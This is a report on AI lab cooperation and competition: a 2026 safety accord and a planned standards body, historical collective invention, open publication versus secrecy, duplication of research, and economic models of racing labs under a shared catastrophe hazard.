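The accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular test. The promise to meet is the part most likely to raise antitrust questions, and a voluntary accord can't exempt the signatories from antitrust law.

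US officials met the six signatories of the AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments don't limit how fast a company may advance, but they could slow one down if its auditor finds a problem that takes time to fix.

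Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The companies are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports at second hand that in September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

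The Authority would lack an important part of the FINRA model, federal oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which helps protect those rules from antitrust claims. Stan reports that the labs wanted federal oversight too, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, a court could see a rule that delayed every member's next model as a private agreement between competitors.

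A standards body can also shut competitors out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies, although the association had followed its own rules.

In 2004, Congress extended the protections for research ventures to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance different interests and give people a way to appeal. Letting smaller developers such as Cohere help write the rules would therefore strengthen the Authority's legal position and answer some of Gomez's criticism.

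## What did open publication among AI labs before 2020 do to the pace of progress?

Open publication probably sped up AI progress in the 2010s, because it let labs build on one another's results within months. Nobody can say by how much, since there is no comparable world in which the same labs kept their findings secret.

Competing companies shared discoveries without a contract long before AI labs did. These older cases help explain why AI labs published so much, and why most of the leading labs later published less.

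### Why rivals share without a contract

Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in England's Cleveland district shared the designs and performance of their blast furnaces with competitors. When one firm built a slightly taller furnace or blew in hotter air, it reported the result, and the next firm to build could go a little further. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80, and the changes saved fuel. Allen (1983) named the practice in *Collective invention*. He found it puzzling because faster progress lowers the price of iron, and so the income of the firm that gave its findings away.

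Cornish mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive. James Watt's patent blocked local engineers from improving the engines until it expired in 1800. From 1811, mine managers published a monthly report on each engine's design and how much water it lifted per bushel of coal. In roughly two decades after 1821, the average engine's performance rose by about 80% and the best engine's more than doubled, according to figures in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001). Nuvolari credits the reports with markedly speeding up improvement. But a new high-pressure engine appeared at about the same time as the first reports, so some of the gain would probably have come without them.

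The Cornish arrangement suited almost everyone involved. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they cared about the performance of the whole district, and better engines made all its ore more valuable. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good result in the report helped an engineer get the next one. Engineers also had no reliable theory for predicting which design would work best, so they learned a lot from other people's results.

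Sharing can also be selective. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) draws on interviews at 11 American steelmakers that melted scrap in small mills. At ten of them, engineers routinely traded secrets with other firms, including some direct competitors. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free. The engineers didn't keep count of favors, but they helped people who could help them in return.

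Von Hippel explains this with a model. Suppose two firms each have one secret. A secret is worth R to a firm if the other firm has it too, and an extra ΔR if the firm has it alone. Each firm gets 2R if both share and R + ΔR if neither does, so sharing is better for both when R is greater than ΔR. With R at $1 million and ΔR at $300,000, each firm gets $2 million if both share and $1.3 million if neither does. A firm could get $2.3 million by taking the other's secret and giving nothing back, but it would probably get no more help after that.

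Von Hippel argues that most trade secrets meet this condition, because a competent engineer could work out the answer with enough time and money. The condition can also stop holding for a while. Aerospace engineers said they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when their companies were about to compete for a big government contract, and started again once someone had won it.

Engineers' interests don't always match their employer's. One steelmaker earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that no other small mill could roll, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting. The sales department was furious. Von Hippel notes that engineers may help competitors partly to improve their chances of being hired by one.

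Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* offers another explanation, which is that firms lose little by sharing while a new technology competes mainly with an old one. Suppose that weaving a yard of cloth costs 10 cents by hand and 6 cents on a power loom, and that there are too few power looms to supply everyone. The price then stays near the hand weavers' cost of 10 cents. A mill that cuts its own cost to 5 cents can share its method with another mill, and both will still sell at about 10. Once power looms supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down to about 6 cents, and the mill can earn an extra cent a yard only by keeping its method secret.

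American weaving seems to fit this account. Mills and machine builders shared many designs from 1817 until 1833, when power looms had already replaced hand weaving of coarse cloth. The Boston Manufacturing Company had little reason to guard its inventions, since from 1817 to 1823 it earned $8,354 from patent licences and paid $718,000 in dividends. But inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s. Bessen and Nuvolari accept that other factors probably contributed to the shift from sharing to patenting.

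### What AI labs shared, and what they got for it

Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* describes open exchange beyond mills and mines, among the people who developed early personal computers between 1975 and 1985. In the 2010s, large companies also shared AI research openly. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* reported in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online as preprints (papers released without waiting for a journal), sometimes with the code. The companies also gave away the software they used to build neural networks, such as Google's TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook's PyTorch in 2017.

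Researchers compared their systems on benchmarks, which are standard tests with public scores. These included the ImageNet contest and, from 2018, GLUE, a set of tests for understanding English. Like the Cornish engine reports, benchmarks let everyone see which designs perform best and copy them.

Hiring was probably the strongest reason to publish. Bostrom points out that AI researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because papers built their reputations, and that the most capable young researchers had the most to gain. Apple, which had been unusually secretive, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. Evidence from biology also suggests that scientists value this freedom. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received and found that employers who let their scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to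 a quarter less pay.

Companies could also profit from ideas they published. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and gains from its own deposits even if other mines copy the method. Similarly, better language software improved Google's search engine and helped it sell advertising, even if others had the same software. Researchers who published also helped their companies understand and use outside work, and a company that made a discovery usually had a head start while others copied it.

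The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested how companies balance these gains against the disadvantage of helping rivals. They took about 800,000 scientific papers by American companies from 1980 to 2015 and checked whose patents cited them. Companies produced more research when their own inventions built on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. Because the study counts published papers, it can't fully distinguish a company that does less science from one that keeps more of it secret, but either response would slow the exchange of findings.

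There is no sign that openness kept AI companies from investing. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. This suggests that the labs' rewards didn't depend much on exclusive use of their methods, though it doesn't show that openness caused the growth or that secretive labs would have spent less.

### From the transformer to GPT-2

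On 12 June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Earlier language systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The largest version in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips, and Google released code for the model.

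OpenAI combined this design with pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large amount of ordinary text and then from a small number of examples of a particular task. Its first GPT model learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. After further training on each task, it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tests. Google researchers had already tried a version of pre-training in 2015, and two other groups published successful versions in early 2018.

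Google's BERT followed GPT by four months. GPT predicted each word using only the words to its left, while Google trained BERT to predict words hidden within sentences from the words on both sides. Google made one version of BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two directly, and found that reading in both directions worked considerably better on tests of understanding.

| Date | Work | What it took from earlier public work | Time since that work |
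|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (Google) | "Attention", a way to link related words, from a university group in Montreal | 33 months |
| June 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | The transformer, and pre-training as others had used it | 12 months after the transformer |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | GPT's combination of the two, and the same collection of books with Wikipedia added | 4 months after GPT |
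| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | GPT's design with small changes, about 13 times larger, and far more text | 8 months after GPT |

OpenAI's GPT-2 owed little to Google's BERT. OpenAI stayed with predicting the next word, although it acknowledged in the GPT-2 paper that BERT had shown the disadvantages of reading text in one direction. The two labs learned from each other but still tried different approaches. The public comparison helped researchers understand both, and next-word prediction later became the basis of chatbots.

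These intervals show how quickly ideas moved, but the papers themselves contributed less than the intervals suggest. Google already had the transformer and its own engineers, so it mainly needed to learn from GPT that the combination worked so well. A secretive company reveals much the same thing when it launches a product. A published method matters most to a lab that would otherwise have to work out the details, as OpenAI would have had to in 2017.

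### If Google had kept the transformer secret

If Google had not published "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017, other researchers would probably have found something similar to the transformer, though it might have taken them a year or more. Several groups were close. A Montreal group had published the attention mechanism in 2014, and in May 2017 Facebook released a translation system that, like the transformer, avoided reading word by word. Google would also have had trouble keeping the transformer secret, because people change jobs. All eight authors eventually left Google, and one later joined OpenAI.

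Without the transformer paper, pre-training would still have continued, since both early 2018 versions used older networks that processed text word by word. But those networks were worse at using long passages, as OpenAI confirmed when it compared them with transformers in January 2020. OpenAI might therefore have built a GPT too weak to justify making it thirteen times larger.

If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would have had a technical lead but might have used it slowly. It had a very profitable search business and released its own chatbot only in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become popular. It would also have had no GPT to respond to in 2018. A delay of one to three years for the whole field seems plausible, but that is a guess based on a few dates. Secrecy could even have sped up progress if another lab had found a better design while looking for its own.

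### Why labs became more secretive

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 because of the risk of misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. It published the method but released only a small version of the model at first, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full version in November. In August, three months before the full release, two recent graduate students released their own version of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. A company that publishes its method but withholds the model can delay copies only until others have both the money and the interest to build one.

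Neither von Hippel's model nor Bessen and Nuvolari's explains this decision, because both leave out harm to outsiders. But OpenAI's commercial position also changed soon afterward. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI published a fairly detailed paper on GPT-3 but withheld the model's weights (the numbers it had learned in training) and sold access to the model.

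By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI was publishing much less. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, and the model was now the product rather than something that improved a search engine. A rival with the same methods could take customers directly, which raised what von Hippel calls ΔR, the extra profit a firm earns by keeping its know-how exclusive.

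Google made a similar change. According to The Washington Post, its head of AI told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to release generative AI papers it considered strategic. This delay resembles the aerospace engineers' behaviour, because the company publishes a finding once keeping it secret is less valuable.

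Bessen and Nuvolari's theory fits this period less well. AI in 2023 still competed mostly with older ways of doing the same work, and labs were short of computing power, so under the theory labs should still have lost little by sharing. The prediction probably failed because the model assumes a competitive market in which no firm can influence the price, whereas a few labs sold distinctive products and each could gain a lot from having the best one. Latecomers can also save money by using a leader's research, as Askell and colleagues note, and that saving had grown with the cost of training.

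### What remained open in 2025 and 2026

Chinese labs published some of the most detailed accounts of how to build a strong model. DeepSeek described its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and released the weights of both. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released with open weights in July 2025, used a design very close to V3's. It also used Muon, a training method that the independent researcher Keller Jordan had published in late 2024. K2 followed V3 by seven months, about as fast as the exchange between OpenAI and Google in 2018.

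The practice continued into 2026. DeepSeek posted a paper on a new way to connect the layers of a neural network at the turn of the year, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January. These releases are only partly open, because the companies generally don't release their training data. After DeepSeek released R1, volunteers led by Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

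The older explanations for sharing apply well to these companies. A lab that is behind the leaders gives up less by publishing, because customers who want the best model will go elsewhere anyway. It also gains users, reputation and improvements made by outsiders. Alibaba, which releases the Qwen models, also sells the cloud computing that people use to run them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection in a fast-changing technology, and that publishing helps attract talented people. If these explanations are right, a Chinese lab that takes the lead will probably publish less.

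Some openness remained in the United States as well. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released its Olmo models with their training data and code. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025 but said little about how it had trained them. Leading labs also continued to publish safety research, which is less useful to a competitor.

### Did openness tighten the race?

Bostrom argued that publishing existing work immediately speeds up its use, because one lab's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. Over a longer period, openness reduces duplication but may also weaken the incentive to invest. He thought a rule forcing every lab to publish could either speed up AI development or slow it down. A single lab that chose to be somewhat more open would more likely speed it up, since its choice doesn't reduce what other labs can earn from their own secrets, though he expected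 only a modest effect.

The record up to 2019 supports the view that open publication sped up progress in the short term. Labs chose to publish, ideas spread within months, and investment kept growing. The record doesn't show what would happen if labs were required to publish, because no such rule existed. Economic models of joint ventures in which firms keep separate budgets suggest that full sharing can lead firms to do less research. These models may not fit the AI labs of the 2010s, which earned most of their money from sources other than their research.

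Bostrom's larger concern was that openness would put more labs close to the lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data. Labs caught up quickly on models that were cheap to train. GPT-3 was far more expensive, and the first models of similar size from other organisations came about a year after its paper. Meta took two years to release one. Published methods let these organisations start, but they still needed the chips, the data and people who could run such a large project. Secrecy hasn't reliably kept competitors far behind either.

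Openness may also have made AI systems more alike. Bostrom warned that labs that share designs could end up with the same flaws and neglect other approaches. But sharing findings doesn't have to have this effect. Cornish engineers kept experimenting with other kinds of engine after one had become standard, and Nuvolari thinks this helped them avoid getting stuck with an inferior design.

Bostrom argues that a close race is dangerous because the leader can't stop to make its system safe. He imagines a safety method that takes six months to add to an otherwise finished AI. A lab with a competitor right behind it might lose its lead by waiting, and the more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safeguard.

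OpenAI did wait about that long with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. It could wait partly because no competitor was selling anything comparable. If it had published its methods in August, rivals with enough chips could have started copying the model during the tests. However, a lab with a secret lead doesn't have to spend the time on safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months, which did more to start the commercial race than any paper had.

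## How much do frontier labs duplicate one another, and how quickly do findings spread?

Competitors usually match a frontier lab's new capability within months, although the leading labs now publish little about their methods. Labs probably repeat many of one another's experiments as they catch up, but no public data show how many.

### Where research compute goes

Before a lab trains a model for release, it runs experiments of various sizes to find out what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending on research compute.

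| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough, partly because about 40% of MiniMax's final-training figure comes from a single video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The OpenAI figure is also getting old. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

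A large exploration budget makes duplication possible but doesn't prove that it happens. Suppose two labs each have 10 units of research compute and use 9 of them to explore. If half of each lab's exploration repeats the other's, sharing that work would save 4.5 of their 20 units, or 22.5%. If only a fifth overlaps, they would save 9%.

Duplicating small experiments costs labs little. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Duplication probably becomes expensive only when labs repeat experiments close to the size of their largest models.

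### Duplication among AI agents

Researchers can observe duplicated work among AI agents, which they can't do with secretive labs. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% on a maths test, while a single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40 papers. The three laboratories improved faster but used far more resources, partly because they sometimes tried similar ideas before seeing each other's results.

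Shared notes don't necessarily prevent duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared a log but made the same improvement to a program two minutes apart. The second agent had read the log only at the start of its session.

Sharing findings seems to help more when the work is also divided up. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared groups of four agents trying to make programs run faster. Agents that shared what they had learned beat independent ones in five of seven cases. When they also had separate roles, they won all seven and cut running times by 2–27%. Labs that only exchanged findings might likewise keep duplicating some work. But copies of one model think much more alike than researchers at different companies do, so the experiment may overstate how much labs would duplicate.

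### From o1 to R1

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. It published graphs showing that o1 became more accurate with more training and more time to reason before answering. But it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

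After o1's preview, DeepSeek took ten weeks to preview a reasoning model and four months to release R1, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though R1 hadn't fully caught up. By comparison, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are less impressed by R1, and claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

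DeepSeek did part of this work itself, publishing the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Moonshot described a similar reasoning model on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Several labs may therefore have already been pursuing the same approach.

They also learned from OpenAI, if only that the approach worked on a large scale. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning, so the outputs could have given DeepSeek o1's answers but little about how o1 reached them.

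The o1 case involved both duplication and spillover, but the four months between the models aren't enough to determine how much of each. That would require knowing when DeepSeek would have finished R1 if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

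How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test, and on whether one compares release dates or scores at a given time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2.

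Dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure the ability to attack computer networks, so the release doesn't prove Amodei wrong.

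Followers also need less compute than the leader did, because training methods keep improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The estimates range from a factor of about 3 a year for the first stage of training to 10 a year for the whole process. At those rates, a lab four months behind would need 31% to 54% less compute than the leader did.

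Some followers appear to have managed with much less than that. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much compute. GPT-5's slightly higher score explains a factor of about 1.3 of that gap, and even the fastest estimate of progress in methods explains only another factor of 3, which leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained. Moonshot may have learned a lot from competitors or used unusually good methods of its own, but the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative and could be wrong.

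### How findings travel

Denain and Wu write that a lab can learn from the leaders by reading their papers, hearing rumours, studying how their models behave, training on their outputs, or just finding out that something is possible.

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and some companies seem to do it on a large scale. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Fast Company Middle East describes an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn why it worked so well. Distillation can pass on a capability without revealing the experiments that produced it, so the follower still doesn't know which approaches failed.

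Researchers who change jobs can take what they know with them. Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI and other labs in mid-2025. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on the Capabilities Index, one point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. But Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new hires alone don't explain the result.

Findings may spread less through departing researchers as AI systems do more of the research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that these systems presumably won't leave a lab to start a competitor.

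If followers save a lot by learning from leaders, they should spend less of their compute on exploration and more on final training. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai divides its spending much as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Why a four-month lag is not a value of β

Because the spillover β is a share of research results and a lag is a length of time, a four-month lag is compatible with almost any β. What the lag means for cooperation depends on its cause.

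If the follower made the same discoveries independently, little leaked, so β is low. The labs paid twice for the same findings, so pooling research could save them a lot. But if they set their budgets together, they would probably also cut their research.

If the follower copied the leader, β is high. A pool would then give its members little knowledge they weren't already getting. A joint budget could still increase research, as it does in the simplest model when β is above one half.

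Labs may also reach similar results because capability depends mostly on compute and they have similar amounts of it. Sharing findings would then make little difference, though combining chips for larger experiments might. This explanation could fit the biggest American labs but fits Chinese ones poorly. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

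Even if a rival copies everything, β depends on how long findings stay useful. Suppose a method is equally valuable every month until something better replaces it, and the rival copies it after four months. If the method lasts two years, the rival gets 20 of the 24 months, or 83% of the benefit. If it lasts six months, the rival gets two of the six, or 33%. So the same four-month lag can put β above or below one half.

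Dated records of experiments would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. An auditor with access to two labs could check whether the follower had tried a method before the leader revealed it, and count the failed experiments that both had run. Compute records would show whether the two labs had similar resources.

When a lab cuts off some competitors' access to its models, outsiders could check whether those competitors fall further behind while others don't. If so, distillation was probably helping them. Researchers could also compare how fast rivals match published and unpublished methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their spending on experiments and the compute behind new models. Those totals would help, but they wouldn't show how many experiments two labs had in common.

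### Does anyone know λ for AI research?

There is no good estimate of the duplication parameter λ for AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), where φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. On their rough figures, research inputs and the efficiency of AI methods have both tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

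Like data on long-run growth, the ratio can't show how much duplication there is. For example, a ratio of 1 fits both λ = 1 with φ = 0 and λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.5.

Modellers who need a value usually assume one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, uses one half for the effect of research compute in its scenario.

Trammell says that the question has barely been studied and doubts that a constant λ can describe very large increases in research. Some experiments must wait for the results of others, and researchers can coordinate only so much work at once, so at any given time, adding researchers eventually stops helping. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and seeing when they start mostly repeating one another. Because every group would start from the same point, the experiment could separate duplication from the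 growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labs can easily replace compute with staff or staff with compute, and near 0 if they need both in fixed proportions.

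The first estimate was 2.58, which means good researchers can largely make up for scarce compute. The second estimate allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow along with a lab's largest models. It was −0.10, effectively zero, which would make compute a hard limit.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a lab can run, one of the quantities that must vary for the second estimate to work.

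*TasteVal* (2026) offers some support for the more optimistic estimate. When Anthropic's Opus 5.0 model acted as a researcher, it found larger compute savings if it could think longer about its experiments. But that thinking also uses chips, so part of the shortage moves from running experiments to thinking about them.

If compute is a hard limit, a pool that runs each large experiment once could free chips for experiments that no member could otherwise run. Those chips matter less if researchers can work around the shortage. The table shows how well each of these quantities is known and how it affects the case for pooling.

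| Quantity | Best figure | Measured or guessed? | Effect on a pool's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spent outside final training | 77–90% at three companies | Estimated from accounts and press reports | A high share leaves more duplication to remove |
| Share of experiments that repeat a rival's | None | Guessed | More overlap favours pooling |
| Lag of open-weight models | About four months | Measured, but varies by test | Unclear without knowing the cause |
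| Spillover β | None | Guessed | A high β means less new knowledge from pooling, but makes a joint budget less likely to cut research |
| λ/(1 − φ) | About 1 to 1.9 | Roughly estimated | None by itself |
| Duplication parameter λ | Often assumed to be about one half | Guessed | A low λ favours pooling if overlap between labs causes it |
| Ease of replacing compute with researchers | 2.58 or about 0 | Estimated, with contradictory results | Pooling chips helps more if replacement is hard |

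## How does cooperation change a lab's reason to push the frontier?

A lab has much more reason to slow down if all its rivals slow down too, because it doesn't fall behind and the danger from every lab's research falls, not just its own. Three economic models from 2026 examine this difference. Unlike the race models described earlier, they include a catastrophe hazard, the chance per unit of time that AI development causes a disaster. The disaster would ruin every lab, so even a purely selfish lab has some reason to hold back. This line of work goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams skimp on safety to be the first to build a powerful AI.

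Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A lab can believe that and still continue at full speed if it would lose more than it gained by being the only one to slow down.

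### How much safer must a month's delay be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its own chips to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

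A lab that finishes early gets its money sooner and is more likely to win a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. But faster research raises the hazard of catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

The condition for slowing down uses five quantities:

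- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting money a month later.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. They keep the rest whoever wins.
- κ measures how much a lead matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- V is the value of a month, the fall in the industry's cumulative hazard when every lab arrives one month later.

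Suppose one of N equal labs considers arriving a month later. Waiting costs it r. Its chance of winning, 1/N, also falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N), which takes a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N off its expected payoff. In return, the danger from its own models falls, but that is only one Nth of the industry's danger, so cumulative hazard falls by V/N. The lab accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

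V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so none falls behind the others and cumulative hazard falls by the full V. The industry therefore accepts the delay if V ≥ r.

Gan's main example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while labs under a common rule need a reduction of only 0.25 points. The three labs would therefore jointly agree to a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 5 points, even though each would refuse it alone.

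Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the prize, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others, and the remaining 0.25 from the ordinary loss of waiting.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The length of the takeoff period, T, depends on the research share x:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ and T₀ are a known research share and the time it takes, ε is how strongly the pace of research responds to compute, and γ is how fast research capacity grows by itself. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute only doubles the pace, so research capacity doubles every year. With a 50% research share taking 18 months, the formula becomes

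2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

where T is in months. A lab that halves its research share to 25% finishes in 22 months, only four months later, because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
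| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The fourth row also describes a form of cooperation. Labs that agreed to split the prize equally, whoever finished first, would have the same incentives as labs whose prize didn't depend on speed. They would take 55 months to finish, even though each still set its own research budget.

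Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the 50% research share. He then picks the value of κ that makes racing labs choose that share. The model takes these numbers as inputs rather than predicting them, and calculates how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule if the scenario were right.

A lower risk shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk, a racing lab requires 1.7 points of hazard reduction per month, and a common rule still requires 0.25. The rule then sets research at 0.72% of compute, and the formula gives a duration of about 48 months. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because labs would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize to win. That is awkward because Gan cites surveys in which AI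 researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, though those surveys don't assume a fast takeoff.

Delay lowers risk only if people learn about safety fast enough. An extra month gives them time to make later models safer, but it also keeps dangerous models running for another month. At the racing pace, the added knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 points, while the longer exposure raises it by 2.6. If nobody learned during the delay, it would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

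Gan has no measurement of how fast people learn. In his example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard of every later model by about 64%. He derives this from the AI Futures Project's judgement that outside safety assessments and a cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. The 69-month figure depends on this assumption, so it doesn't hold if a year's pause would achieve little.

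The 69-month figure also depends on compute growing at the same rate whatever the labs do. By the end, each lab would have nearly 2,900 times the compute it started with and would have used almost none of it for capability research. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during that time, and harm to anyone other than the labs. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for going slower.

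### One lab that slows down alone

A single lab's restraint hardly delays the technology. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By the formula, they then finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring.

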